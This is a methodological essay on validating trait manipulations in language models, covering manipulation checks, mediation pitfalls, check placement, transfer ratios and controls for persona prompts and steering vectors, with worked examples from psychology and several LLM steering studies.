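Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that her prompt made the model more risk-averse. Her questionnaire repeats phrases from the prompt, so the model would pass 95% of the time if its attitude had changed and 80% of the time if it had not. A pass raises the probability of a change from 50% to only 54%. With a check built from separate material, those pass rates might be 90% and 10%, and a pass would raise the probability to 90%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a check can be useful without being conclusive, so the argument that checks prove nothing is too strong. A check's value depends mostly on how often a model passes without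 having changed, and sharing material with the manipulation raises that rate.

The researcher can estimate the rate. Olivier Klein, a psychologist quoted in the article on suspicion probes, suggests running a second version of an experiment in which researchers tell participants to act as the researchers seem to expect. If the effect appears in both versions, participants' wish to comply probably plays a role. Similarly, the researcher could remove the cautious persona and tell the model that she expects cautious answers on the questionnaire. If the model then scores as high as it did with the persona, the questionnaire cannot distinguish a changed attitude from compliance.

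Now suppose that the persona did make the model more risk-averse but also made it refuse more often, and that the refusals, which the researcher counts as safe choices, produced the whole difference in the gambles. The model would pass the check just as often as it would if risk aversion had produced the difference. The ratio in the formula is then 1, so the pass doesn't help her distinguish between the two explanations. Fayant and colleagues are right that no score for the intended trait, however good, can establish specificity. The researcher also has to measure the other things that may have changed, as Fiedler and colleagues ask of a diagnostic check. Gruijters, too, puts the specificity of manipulations first among the things to assess in place of checks. The two sides therefore recommend similar measurements, though only one calls them manipulation checks. Fayant and colleagues correctly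 object that nobody can measure every alternative, but ruling out the most likely ones still narrows down the explanations.

Checks are perhaps most useful when the model's choices do not change. The hypothesis may then be wrong, or the prompt may have been too weak, and a passed check makes the second explanation less likely. Fayant and colleagues doubt even this, since the prompt may have changed something that is only correlated with the trait. The same formula applies here, so a check that rarely gives false passes is still informative.

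In published work, a reported pass may tell readers little because almost every check passes. A meta-analysis of moral dilemmas, *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, included 58 effects from studies with at least one check, and the studies reported a successful check for 56 of them. Effect sizes did not differ significantly between studies with and without a successful check. Researchers may also have run failed checks that they never published.

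### Why mediation through the check does not settle the cause

Some psychologists also enter the check score into a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. The analysis multiplies the manipulation's effect on the check score by the relationship between that score and the outcome among participants in the same condition. If the product is clearly different from zero, they conclude that the manipulation affected the outcome by changing the trait.

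Hauser and colleagues object that this conclusion goes beyond what the experiment can support. The researcher assigned the manipulation at random, but she did not assign the check scores, so their relationship with the outcome is only a correlation. A small model shows how far wrong this can go. Let X be 1 with the cautious prompt and 0 without it, M the check score, and Y the percentage of safe choices:

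M = aX + U + e

Y = cX + U + f

Here U is anything that varies from run to run and affects both measures, such as how wary the model's opening sentences happened to be, while e and f are independent noise. Nothing in Y depends on the trait that M is supposed to measure. Yet in a regression of Y on X and M, the coefficient of M is

b = var(U) / (var(U) + var(e))

If the two variances are equal, b is 0.5. Suppose the prompt raises both the check score and the safe choices by 20 points. The analysis then attributes 20 × 0.5 = 10 points of the effect to the trait, although none of the effect passed through it. More runs would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

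Mediation estimates also become less stable as the manipulation gets stronger and the check more precise, because the check score becomes almost a copy of the experimental condition. Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, found this instability in both the coefficients and their standard errors when they simulated experiments with 100 participants under 72 combinations of conditions. In one of their settings, the trait has a correlation of 0.95 with both the condition and the check score. The check's correlation with the condition is then about 0.90, which multiplies the variance of its estimated coefficient by 1/(1 − 0.90²), or more than 5.

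This problem can easily arise with language models. For example, the model with an extraversion prompt always got the maximum score, and if the model with the introversion prompt had been equally consistent, the check score would have carried the same information as the condition. No regression could then have separated the two.

A related mistake is to sort participants by their check scores. In the 1950s, the psychologist Stanley Schachter tried to make people anxious and tested whether this made them prefer to wait with others. When some follow-up experiments failed to raise anxiety significantly, he regrouped the participants by how anxious they said they were and found a relationship that the original groups had not shown. Hauser and colleagues point out that this evidence is only correlational, because random assignment no longer determines who is in which group.

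A researcher does something similar if she drops the runs in which her cautious model fails the check. Suppose the prompt has no effect, and half of all runs happen to start cautiously. Those runs pass the check and choose the safe option 70% of the time, while the rest fail it and choose the safe option 30% of the time. She compares the manipulated runs she kept, which average 70%, with all the unmanipulated runs, which average 50%, and reports a 20-point effect where there is none.

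### When the check changes the outcome

Hauser and colleagues' other main objection is that a check can act as a second manipulation, because answering a question may change how people think or feel. They cite studies in which a check removed or produced an effect. Sadness lowered people's satisfaction with life in general, but not if researchers first asked about their feelings, perhaps because participants then attributed the sadness to the sad material. In experiments on recall, how easily participants remembered something affected their later judgments only if they had already rated how easy it was.

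It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a check changed the result, as a dispute over a well-known experiment shows. The original study found that people judged cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile. A large replication found no such effect, but it had added a video camera to verify that participants were following the instructions. A later experiment found the effect without a camera but not with one. The difference between those two results was not statistically significant, so researchers still disagree about whether the camera explains the failed replication.

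These examples show that a check can change a result, but not how often it does. Not every check does. The replication about animals used for food cites work in which factual questions made people more attentive without weakening the result. Hauser and colleagues write that the only way to know whether a given check changes the result is to run the experiment with and without it. Few researchers do anything like this. In a count of 614 empirical papers from five journals, 204 had a manipulation check, and 180 of those used a verbal check and never varied its position.

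The full design has four groups, one for each combination of including or omitting the manipulation and including or omitting the check. Suppose the researcher gives her model a risk questionnaire and then a gamble in the same conversation, and gets these results.

| | Safe choices without the questionnaire | Safe choices after the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 50% | 55% |
| Cautious persona | 65% | 80% |
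| Effect of the persona | 15 points | 25 points |

The questionnaire adds 10 points to the apparent effect of the persona, and detecting a difference of that size takes many runs. With one choice per run and n runs in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is at most 1/√n. An 80% chance of detecting 10 points at the usual 5% level requires a standard error of about 3.6 points, or roughly 780 runs per group. That many runs is often cheap with a language model, though it would be a very large experiment with people.

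### Measuring the same state twice

A manipulation check run before the outcome measure may affect the outcome. If a psychologist runs it afterwards instead, the induced state may have faded, or participants may infer it from what they have just done. For example, participants who have punished someone may conclude that they must have been angry.

With a language model, she can avoid the choice by giving the cautious model the questionnaire in one conversation and the gambles in another. The model's next answer depends on its weights, the text in its context, any vector added to its activations and the sampling settings. If she starts both conversations with all of these the same, neither task can affect the model's answers on the other.

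The same method works in the middle of a long interaction. To find out whether the persona still has an effect after 50 turns, she can copy the transcript at that point, add the questionnaire to the copy, record the answers and discard the copy. The original conversation then continues with the gambles as if it had never included the questionnaire, which a psychologist can't arrange with a person.

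If she leaves the questionnaire in the conversation, the problem that Hauser and colleagues describe arises directly, because the model predicts its next words from text that now includes the questions and its answers. A model that has just written "strongly disagree" beside several statements about enjoying risk may choose the sure sum to stay consistent with those answers. The choices can also affect the questionnaire. If it comes after 50 safe choices, the model can read those choices in its context and describe itself accordingly, even if the persona had no effect on its answers when the questionnaire was given alone.

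| Where the check goes | What it measures | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot study | Whether the manipulation works before the main study | The main study uses a different model version, prompt or setting |
| Parallel copy | The state from which the model begins the outcome task | The copy omits something, such as stored memory or the steering vector |
| Same context, before the outcome | The state before the outcome task | The questions and answers influence the choices |
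| Same context, after the outcome | The state after the outcome task | The choices influence the answers |

Hauser and colleagues prefer a pilot because it leaves the main experiment undisturbed. *Do Health Messages Come from Mars or Venus?* (2026) moved its checks into five pilot tests after early trials showed that a longer questionnaire tired participants. Fatigue is no reason to avoid checking a model in a fresh context, but a pilot can still show that a prompt is too weak before the researcher pays for the main study. If she uses the pilot to choose among several prompts, she has to measure the chosen one again on fresh runs.

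The parallel copy is usually the best place for the main check, since it uses the exact conditions of the study without changing the outcome. But a copy of the transcript would not include any notes the agent kept in a file or changes it made with a tool, and a company may update a hosted model between the two runs. Using a copy also does not make the check a better measure, since a familiar questionnaire can still prompt stock answers.

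Giving the questionnaire and the gambles in separate runs also affects what the researcher can analyse. Run 17 of the questionnaire and run 17 of the gambles come from the same distribution, but nothing else links them, so she cannot correlate them run by run. She can instead compare averages across prompts. For example, she could write ten cautious prompts and check whether those that raise the questionnaire score most also produce the most safe choices. That correlation could still come from another difference among the prompts.

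Sometimes a researcher can avoid asking a question at all. Hauser and colleagues recommend *unobtrusive measures*, which participants do not notice, such as counting how often someone writes "we" instead of "I" in an essay. The social-network simulation in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* similarly scored the traits in posts that the agents were already writing. Scoring adds nothing to the model's context unless the scores are put into it. But if the outcome, such as polarization, is also measured from the posts, the check and the outcome rely on the same text.

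### Which questions language-model checks have answered

Researchers in one 2024 experiment gave models a Big Five inventory before a reasoning task. The inventory tests whether the manipulation changed how a model describes itself. Such a change is evidence about the trait, but it can reflect uptake alone if the inventory resembles the prompt. Because the inventory scores five traits, it can also reveal some failures of specificity, such as an extraversion prompt that raises neuroticism too. It would not detect a change in the length of the model's reasoning, which may be the more important side effect for a reasoning task. The order of the tests matters only if the inventory stays in the context, so it makes no difference when each test has its own conversation.

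Another experiment from 2024 gave each persona a personality test 100 times. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.03. Repetition therefore reduces the random error for one test under one prompt, but it doesn't remove the effect of wording that the prompt and the test share. The 100 runs also don't represent 100 different people or 100 ways of describing an extravert. Like the single inventory, the repeated test measures the trait only through self-description, and it shows specificity only for the other traits the test includes.

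A 2026 experiment relied on another study to validate its manipulation. Chester and Lasko counted this kind of citation as evidence of validity, and it can be good evidence if the earlier study addressed the right question with the same materials. But the citation alone leaves all three questions open for the new experiment. Hauser and colleagues warn that a pilot should use people like the eventual participants and take place shortly before the main study, because words and fashions change. For a language model, the equivalent is using the same model version, exact prompt wording, and sampling settings. Dhoot and colleagues' uneven results with Gemma and Qwen showed that the choice of model can matter a great deal. Rerunning the earlier study's check on the new model would show whether the validation carries over, and would usually take far less work than the main experiment.

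## Choosing trait measures that were not used to induce the trait

A researcher choosing a manipulation check has to consider how much it shares with the materials that induced the trait. Suppose she uses 40 statements about risk, such as "I avoid unnecessary risks". The model rates how well each statement describes it, once under cautious system prompts and once under bold ones, and the difference in activations gives her a steering vector. Her outcome measure will be the model's choices between gambles. To check the vector, she could use anything from 40 more statements of the same kind to a task in which the model never describes itself.

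### How far each measure is from the contrast set

The table orders five possible checks by how much they share with the 40 statements. The third column lists explanations that a changed score would make unlikely, and the fourth lists what each check still shares with the contrast set.

| Check | Example for risk aversion | What a change makes unlikely | What the check still shares |
|---|---|---|---|
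| New items in the same format | Forty new statements from the same author | The vector captured only noise or details of the original items | Author, wording, answer format, definition |
| Another questionnaire for the trait | DOSPERT, which asks about specific risky activities | The vector captured one author's stock phrases | Self-description on a fixed scale |
| Another answer format | For each activity, the model states the highest chance of loss it would accept | The vector pushes answers towards one end of a scale | Self-description, open mention of risk |
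| Free text | The model writes what it would do about a tight flight connection, and a judge rates the answer | The vector affects only short, fixed answers | A described decision instead of a real one, perhaps the definition in the judge's rubric |
| Behavioural task in another domain | The model runs a simulated warehouse and decides how much spare stock to hold | The vector changes only what the model writes about itself | The definition of the trait |

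New statements from the same author are the cheapest check. If the vector does not change the model's answers to them, it will probably not change much else, and the researcher can fix it before paying for a larger test. A published questionnaire uses another author's wording, though the model may have stock answers to a well-known one.

The order depends on the manipulation. If she had built the vector from short stories about cautious and bold people, free text would share the most with it and the questionnaires would share less. Most steps in the table also change several things at once. Going from DOSPERT to written scenarios changes the items, the answer format and the scoring. If the effect disappears between the two, she knows that it depended on something they do not share, but not what.

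The check also has to be clearly different from the outcome measure, so a questionnaire about lotteries would be unsuitable here. The flight connection and the warehouse are suitable because neither involves a choice between sums of money with stated odds.

### What happens when the answer format changes

The cleanest comparison keeps the question the same and changes only the answer format. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison with a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it, which an earlier study had built from multiple-choice questions. A system prompt told Llama 2 7B Chat never to let its user change it, and the user then asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The steered model chose "yes" when the question listed "yes" and "no" as options, but without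 the options it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

One question is only an illustration, but a larger test also found a weak effect. For 50 open-ended prompts, Pres and colleagues measured the likelihood that the model assigned to corrigible and incorrigible replies written by GPT-4. On the quarter of the replies where the unsteered model did worst, steering lowered the rescaled log-likelihood of the corrigible replies by 0.01 and that of the incorrigible ones by 0.04, a change in the gap of 0.03 in the intended direction. A different method, used to make the model more truthful, moved the corresponding gap by 0.16. Because GPT-4 wrote the replies, the test does not show what the steered model would have written itself.

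Later studies of newer models have found both failures and successes in free text. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain every answer. They used the explanations as character descriptions and had the model answer ten general questions in the manner of each description. They then regressed the characters' trait scores on the activations to get a direction for each trait.

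In a test of the direction for extraversion, the model chose the five statements that fitted it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. As the steering strength increased from negative to positive, its choices shifted in steps from introverted to extraverted statements. This shift was most reliable when the direction was computed from activations averaged over the whole prompt, including the character description. Directions computed from the prompt's last token did not steer reliably.

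The paper counts five of the ten statements as coming from the source questionnaire, but six match its list of questionnaire items word for word, including four of the five introverted statements. A check should at least establish whether the vector works as well on new statements as on those from the questionnaire. The paper does not report results for the two groups separately, so a reader cannot tell.

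The effect disappeared when the system prompt described an extraverted character. The model then gave extraverted answers at every vector strength, even when the vector pushed towards introversion. Researchers who plan to combine a vector with a persona prompt should therefore test the two together.

Frising and Balcells steered the model while it wrote open text, in which it described a difficult decision or dealt with an unhappy customer. They read the answers without scoring them and saw little change. They suggest that personality may show only subtly in such answers, or that the situation overrides the vector. It might also matter that they added the vector at the last token of the prompt, where it could affect a short list of picks more than the later sentences of a long answer.

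Some of these open questions overlapped with those the researchers used to collect the activations for the vector. "What are the primary colors?" appeared in both sets, and each set had a question about a difficult decision. The forced-choice statements instead resembled the content of the character descriptions, which consisted of explanations of questionnaire answers. This similarity in content seems to have mattered more than the overlap in questions.

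Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared more methods on more measures. Besides the scenario test that GPT-4o scores, they used a multiple-choice inventory in which the model rates how accurately statements describe it, and a classifier that scores the language of the model's essays.

For extraversion, prompts that included example statements changed the scores on all three measures and separated the essays especially well. A vector added at a narrow band of middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on the scenarios and the essays. Fine-tuning did well only on the inventory. (An appendix complicates this, because it lists extraversion among the traits on which one kind of fine-tuning was weak on the inventory.)

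The training data may explain this. In the personality data, the model had to answer yes or no to whether it agreed with statements such as "I hate new ideas and artistic things". This is close to the format of the inventory, so fine-tuning may mainly have taught the model how to respond to statements about itself. But the vectors came from the same collection of statements and still changed free text, so a contrast set in a narrow format can have effects outside that format.

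The same researchers reported exact figures for their experiments on emotions. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards emotions such as anger and joy, then asked it to pick its current emotion from a list. The model also wrote free text, such as an invented memory or the continuation of an ambiguous scene, and a GPT-4o model labelled the emotion in it.

| Method | Material behind it | Correct emotion in multiple choice | Correct emotion in free text |
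|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | Statements describing the emotion | 100% | 87.3% |
| Vector at two middle layers | Reddit comments, each after an instruction that named the emotion | 98.6% | 74.5% |
| Vector at all layers | Neutral sentences rewritten with emotion | 1.7% | 72.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Neutral sentences rewritten with emotion | 46.7% | 73.5% |
| Preference training | Social media posts labelled by emotion | 34.0% | 57.8% |

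Here fine-tuning did better in free text than in multiple choice, the opposite of the result for extraversion. This fits the training data, from which the model had learned to rewrite neutral sentences in an emotional tone, a task closer to writing free text than to choosing from a list of labels. Emotions and personality traits differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but free text is clearly not the harder test for every manipulation.

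Applying the vector at all layers gave a more extreme case. The model wrote text with the right emotion 72.7% of the time but picked the right label out of nine only 1.7% of the time, below the 11% expected by chance. A researcher who had used only the multiple-choice check would have concluded that the vector did nothing.

Shared wording may explain much of the 98.6% in the second row. Each Reddit comment followed an instruction to pretend to be a human experiencing a particular emotion, and the answer options named the same emotions. In one variant, the researchers split each comment in two and put only the second half in the model's own turn. The steered model picked the right label 94.3% of the time when they averaged activations over all the tokens, including the instruction, but only 24.3% of the time when they averaged over just the second half of the comment. Its free-text score hardly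 changed (72.5% and 69.9%). One would expect these results if the all-token vector contained something close to the emotion's name. However, the second-half vector also made the text less fluent, so the two vectors may differ in quality as well as content.

The researcher with the 40 statements can run a similar test by computing one vector from all the tokens and another from only the tokens of the model's answers, then comparing them on the questionnaire and on the written scenarios. If the two do equally well on the scenarios but the all-token vector does far better on the questionnaire, part of its questionnaire score probably comes from the wording of the prompts.

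### New tasks that keep the old wording

A behavioural task on a new subject can look distant from the contrast set yet repeat most of its wording. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived a vector from the Dictator Game, using a contrast set of two system prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish". They split the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into many features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to do this, and built the vector from 655 features associated with that difference. They then tested the vector in several other games.

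Without a persona, the model gave away 46.4% of its money on average. The generous prompt raised this only to 49.1%, while the selfish prompt lowered it to 22.1%. The difference between the two prompts is therefore mostly a difference between selfish and ordinary behaviour.

In the Trust Game, an investor sends part of $100 to another player, who receives triple that amount and may return some of it. The model invested 16.4% without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness. Contributions in a public goods game and offers in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the proposed split, shifted in the same directions.

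The games have different rules and incentives, so the vector evidently does more than change answers to one game. But every prompt included the instruction to output "ONLY an integer x", and nearly all described the model as paired with another player. A vector that made "50" more likely and "0" less likely would raise the model's answers in all of these games. This is a serious possibility because, in the paper's own analysis, some of the features most strongly promote the tokens "split" and "50", and others promote "zero" and "0".

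In the Ultimatum Game, the model also played the responder, who states the smallest offer it would accept. A more altruistic responder should accept less, because the other player then keeps more. Steering towards generosity instead raised the minimum. This is consistent with a concern for equal shares or a push towards larger numbers, but altruism alone would not predict it.

Zhang and colleagues used three reasoning puzzles that also have integer answers to test whether the steering vector raises numbers in general. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. Steering had a negligible effect on the answers, so the vector does not raise every number the model writes. But the puzzles have correct answers. If the model assigns nearly all its probability to $1 for the ball, steering might not change that answer even if it would change the answer to an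 open question about how to divide $100.

A stricter placebo would keep the $100, the request for an integer and the wording about dividing money, but remove the other person, for example by having the model divide $100 between two accounts of its own. Zhang and colleagues included tasks about risk and delay in which the model allocated $100 for itself, but they ran these as tests of related preferences and report the results only as plotted distributions.

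Another option is to keep the game and change the response format. The model could play the Trust Game by writing a message to the other player, and a judge could then read the message to find the amount offered. Sun and Zhang's altruism vector had an effect across two tasks that differ more than these formats do. It came from written answers to moral dilemmas and changed how much the model gave away in the Dictator Game.

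### Measuring how much of the effect carries over

To compare a near measure with a distant one, the researcher needs a common scale. She can divide each change by the standard deviation of the scores without the manipulation:

d = (mean with manipulation − mean without) / standard deviation without

The *transfer ratio* is then

transfer ratio = d(distant) / d(near)

If steering raises scores on new statements by 1.5 standard deviations and spare stock in the warehouse by 0.3 standard deviations, the ratio is 0.3/1.5 = 20%. The ratio is meaningful only if the effect on new statements is clearly different from zero, because dividing by a small, noisy number can give almost any result.

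The ratio can be imprecise even when the near effect is large. Suppose the distant effect is d = 0.3 and the near effect is d = 1.5. With 200 independent runs per condition on each measure, the standard error of each d is about 0.1. The relative error of the ratio is about √((0.1/0.3)² + (0.1/1.5)²) ≈ 0.34, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 7% to 33%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller effect, so extra runs on the distant measure improve the ratio's precision more than extra runs on the near one.

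A ratio of 20% can arise because the distant instrument is insensitive to changes in the trait, even if little of the original effect was an artefact of shared material. The essay classifier that Banayeeanzade and colleagues used was right about 61% of the time on human essays. If it makes errors equally often in both directions, a manipulation that turned every essay from introverted to extraverted would raise the share it labels extraverted from 39% to 61%, a measured change of 22 points when the true change was 100.

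A *positive control* is a manipulation that should change the score if the instrument works. The simplest is a direct instruction in the system prompt, such as "Avoid risk wherever you can". The researcher gives the unsteered model this instruction and runs both measures again. The table shows two results she might get, with changes in standard deviations.

| Manipulation | Change on new statements | Change in spare stock | Transfer ratio |
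|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 1.5 | 0.3 | 20% |
| Direct instruction, first possible result | 2.0 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Direct instruction, second possible result | 2.0 | 1.6 | 80% |

With the first result, the instruction carries over no better than the vector, so the low ratio could come from the warehouse task itself and is not evidence that the vector is narrower than an instruction. With the second result, the task can register a large change in risk aversion, so the vector's low ratio reflects something about the vector. The vector carries over 20/80 = 25% as well as the instruction.

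This comparison also removes an awkward feature of the standard deviation. In people, it describes how much individuals differ. For a single model, it depends on the sampling settings, and it can be zero if the model always gives the same answer. The relative figure does not need it, because each measure's standard deviation appears in both ratios and cancels:

relative transfer = (vector's distant change / instruction's distant change) / (vector's near change / instruction's near change)

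The researcher can put raw scores, such as questionnaire points or units of stock, into this formula as long as she measures all the changes from the same baseline.

The prompts with examples in the study by Banayeeanzade and colleagues can serve as a positive control for their fine-tuned models. Those prompts clearly changed the essay scores, so the classifier, though poor, could detect at least a strong change in extraversion. The weak essay results for fine-tuning are therefore more informative than the classifier's accuracy would suggest. An equivalent control for the open-text result of Frising and Balcells would be to have the model answer the same questions with a description of an extravert in the prompt, and have a judge score those answers alongside the steered ones. If the description changed the scores and the vector did not, the choice of questions would not explain the vector's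 lack of effect.

A positive control can also reveal a ceiling effect. In the scenario test, the prompts with examples pushed nearly all extraversion ratings to 5 out of 5. If a near measure hits its maximum, the recorded change is too small and the transfer ratio is too high. A ceiling on the distant measure lowers the ratio. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that models are already very agreeable without steering, which leaves little room for an increase. A researcher can get around this by steering in both directions and comparing the high condition with the low one.

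The wording of the instruction affects what the control shows. "Hold as much spare stock as you can" would test only whether the score can change, while "Avoid risk wherever you can" would also test whether the model connects risk aversion with spare stock. If only the first instruction changes the score, the model does not respond to the task as one about risk, and the researcher may have chosen the wrong task.

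### Whether a distant measure still measures the trait

If a vector changes questionnaire answers but not behavior in the warehouse task, holding spare stock may have little to do with risk aversion. Risk attitudes can differ between domains, which is why DOSPERT separates them, and training on lotteries had its clearest effect on DOSPERT's financial items. A weak result in the warehouse might mean that caution with money and caution with stock are separate dispositions in this model.

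A task can also depend on several traits at once. An investor who sends more in the Trust Game may be more generous, expect more in return, or be more willing to take a risk. Zhang and colleagues also used a version of the Dictator Game in which the money quadruples on its way to the other player and none of it can come back, so trust and risk play no part. Steering towards generosity increased giving in that version too. Trust and risk are therefore less likely to fully explain the Trust Game result, though both games use the same integer format.

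The researcher can apply the same method to the warehouse. Holding more spare stock might reflect a dislike of running out, but it might also reflect a tendency to choose large numbers. She could add a version in which holding too much is risky, because the goods spoil or the price might collapse. A risk-averse model should then order less, while a model that favours large numbers would still order more.

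She should also decide which situations the trait covers before she sees the results. Suppose she defines risk aversion as a pattern across money, health and work, and includes the warehouse task because it concerns work. If the general instruction changes the amount of stock and the vector does not, she can't then exclude the task by saying it measures something else. But if she meant only choices about money, the warehouse task was a poor test of her claim, and a better distant measure would be a financial decision in another form, such as written advice on whether to insure a house.

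Using two or three distant tasks makes the objection easier to assess. The vector might fail to change the scores on one task because that task depends on some other trait. This explanation is less likely if the vector fails on every task while the general instruction changes the scores on all of them. The vector has then probably induced something narrower than risk aversion, such as the model's tendency to describe itself as cautious, and the study should give it that name.

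## Testing whether a change in self-description reaches behaviour

Researchers usually check an induced trait with a questionnaire because questionnaires are convenient. The items and scoring rules already exist, psychologists have tried the items on people, and a model can answer all 44 items of the Big Five Inventory in seconds. Kocielnik and colleagues note that earlier work on personality in language models almost always measured only self-reports or generated text.

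A questionnaire also tends to resemble a trait prompt more than any other measure does, because both describe kinds of people. For example, a researcher might write "Act as if you're someone who avoids risk" and then use an inventory whose items begin "I see myself as someone who". A model can therefore score highly by echoing its prompt, a problem related to common-method variance.

Models can easily tell what a questionnaire item measures. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, showed seven models an item with the definition of a trait or value and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which penalises both missed matches and false alarms and equals 1 when every answer is correct. The average F1 was between 0.69 and 0.83 on four standard questionnaires. It was only 0.09 on replies to realistic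 user queries, although human raters had linked those replies to the same traits and values.

The same researchers then rewrote the questionnaire items to make the trait less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". With the original Big Five items, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's ratings, averaged over eight models. With the rewritten items it explained 24%, where random labels would explain about 9%. A questionnaire on values showed a smaller and less certain drop. Part of the consistency that makes a questionnaire score look like a trait therefore comes from recognisable wording, and researchers can reduce that part by rewriting items in the same way.

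### Personas that questionnaires detect and tasks hardly do

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave persona prompts to 12 instruction-tuned models and measured both self-description and behaviour. Six had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The others were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

The researchers built two personas from trait keywords, using three prompting strategies from earlier studies. One was agreeable, and the other was high in self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. They tested the agreeable persona for sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again after a user had stated the opposite opinion, and the researchers recorded whether the model changed its answer. They gave the other persona the Columbia Card Task, which measures risk-taking, because people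 with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks.

Each of their regressions used a model's scores to predict whether the persona had been in the prompt, which is the reverse of the usual direction. The coefficient is the change in the log-odds of "persona present" for a one-standard-deviation increase in the score.

| Persona | Score | Coefficient across the three strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
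| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking in the card task | −0.14 to 0.20 |

The paper highlights a coefficient of 3.95 for agreeableness, which multiplies the odds by e^3.95, or about 52. The corresponding coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03. The two are not strictly comparable, because the self-report regressions used six trait scores at once and the behavioural ones used a single score, but the difference is far too large for that to explain.

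The result for sycophancy is also fairly precise. A coefficient of 0.03 with p = 0.67 implies a standard error of about 0.07 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.11 to 0.17. With a single predictor and a small effect, the coefficient is close to the difference between the group means in standard deviations. The agreeable persona therefore changed average sycophancy by less than a fifth of a standard deviation in that analysis, although the coefficient was clearly above zero under at least one prompting strategy.

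The card task result is harder to interpret because self-regulation is not the same as risk aversion. A model could fully adopt the self-regulated persona and still decide that turning over many cards was the best plan. The questionnaire did not isolate self-regulation either, since the persona had a larger coefficient for conscientiousness (4.2 to 4.8) than for its intended trait. A clearer test would induce an attitude to risk and then measure risk-taking.

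### Giving the same push in both tests

Kocielnik and colleagues ran that test with steering vectors. A persona prompt mixes with whatever text follows it, so it may put the model in one state for a questionnaire and another for a game. With steering, the researchers could add the same direction, at a matched strength, during both. They built vectors for risk-taking in nine ways, which fall into four families:

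- **Task instructions** (two ways). One contrast set told the model "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" or told it to be extremely cautious. The other stated an intention to follow a gain-seeking or a loss-averse strategy in the game.
- **Own choices** (two ways). These compared activations from rounds in which the unsteered model took more risk with activations from rounds in which it took less.
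- **Risk dispositions** (three ways). These used descriptions of a person, such as one who "seeks thrills and adventure", and their opposites.
- **Big Five profiles** (two ways). These described someone imaginative, outgoing and careless, for example, without mentioning risk.

The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B. In their version of the card task, a model is told how many of 32 cards bring a loss and how large the gains and losses are, then states how many it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump adds money but may burst the balloon and lose the money, and the model states in advance how many times it would pump. The score in both games is the log-odds of choosing more than half the maximum.

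The questionnaires were DOSPERT and the Big Five Inventory. Kocielnik and colleagues combined the inventory's five traits into a profile that accompanies risk-taking in people: high openness and extraversion, and low conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. They gave each test separately and read the probability of each possible answer directly from the model, which removes sampling noise.

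### Comparing a vector with random directions

Any large enough push to the activations will change a model's answers. To find out how much an uninformative push does, Kocielnik and colleagues generated eight random directions for each model and added them at the same layers and strength. They measured every effect as a *swing*, the score with the vector added minus the score with it subtracted. They then divided by the spread of the random swings:

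effect in control SDs = swing of the vector / standard deviation of the random swings

If random directions have swings with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the vector's swing is 0.40, the effect is 8 control SDs. Dividing by the control SD makes models easier to compare. In the card task, the swings of the constructed vectors varied ten times as much in Qwen as in Ministral, and random directions also had the largest effects in the models that were easiest to steer. This unit is less useful for DOSPERT, where a model's response to random directions did not predict its response to the constructed vectors.

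A vector passed if its average swing was more than 3.5 control standard deviations from the random average in the intended direction. The researchers took this limit from the 99% range of a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, because eight random directions give an uncertain estimate of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were known precisely, the limit would be 2.6.

Each cell counted in the table is one combination of method, model and test. For the two families built from a game, the behavioural columns use the same game the vector came from.

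| Source of the vector | Behaviour: cells passed | Behaviour: median effect | Self-report: cells passed | Self-report: median effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on the Big Five |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | Few | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions and Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 31 of 40 | 6.6 and 8.9 |

The last row matters most for someone who induces a trait by describing it. If she had used only a questionnaire as her check, the manipulation would have passed in about three-quarters of cases, but the model did not take clearly more risk in any of the matching behavioural tests.

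Stronger steering did not change this. At strengths up to eight times the original, the average behavioural effect of the description-based vectors stayed between 0.0 and 1.3 control SDs. Some models responded at high strength, but inconsistently. Qwen turned over fewer cards when a description of a risk-taker should have made it turn over more, while several models took more risks in the balloon task.

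The card task provides better evidence than the balloon task. Before the researchers rescaled the probabilities, valid answers received 98% of the probability on the card question but only 4% on the balloon question, because the models rarely answered it with a bare number.

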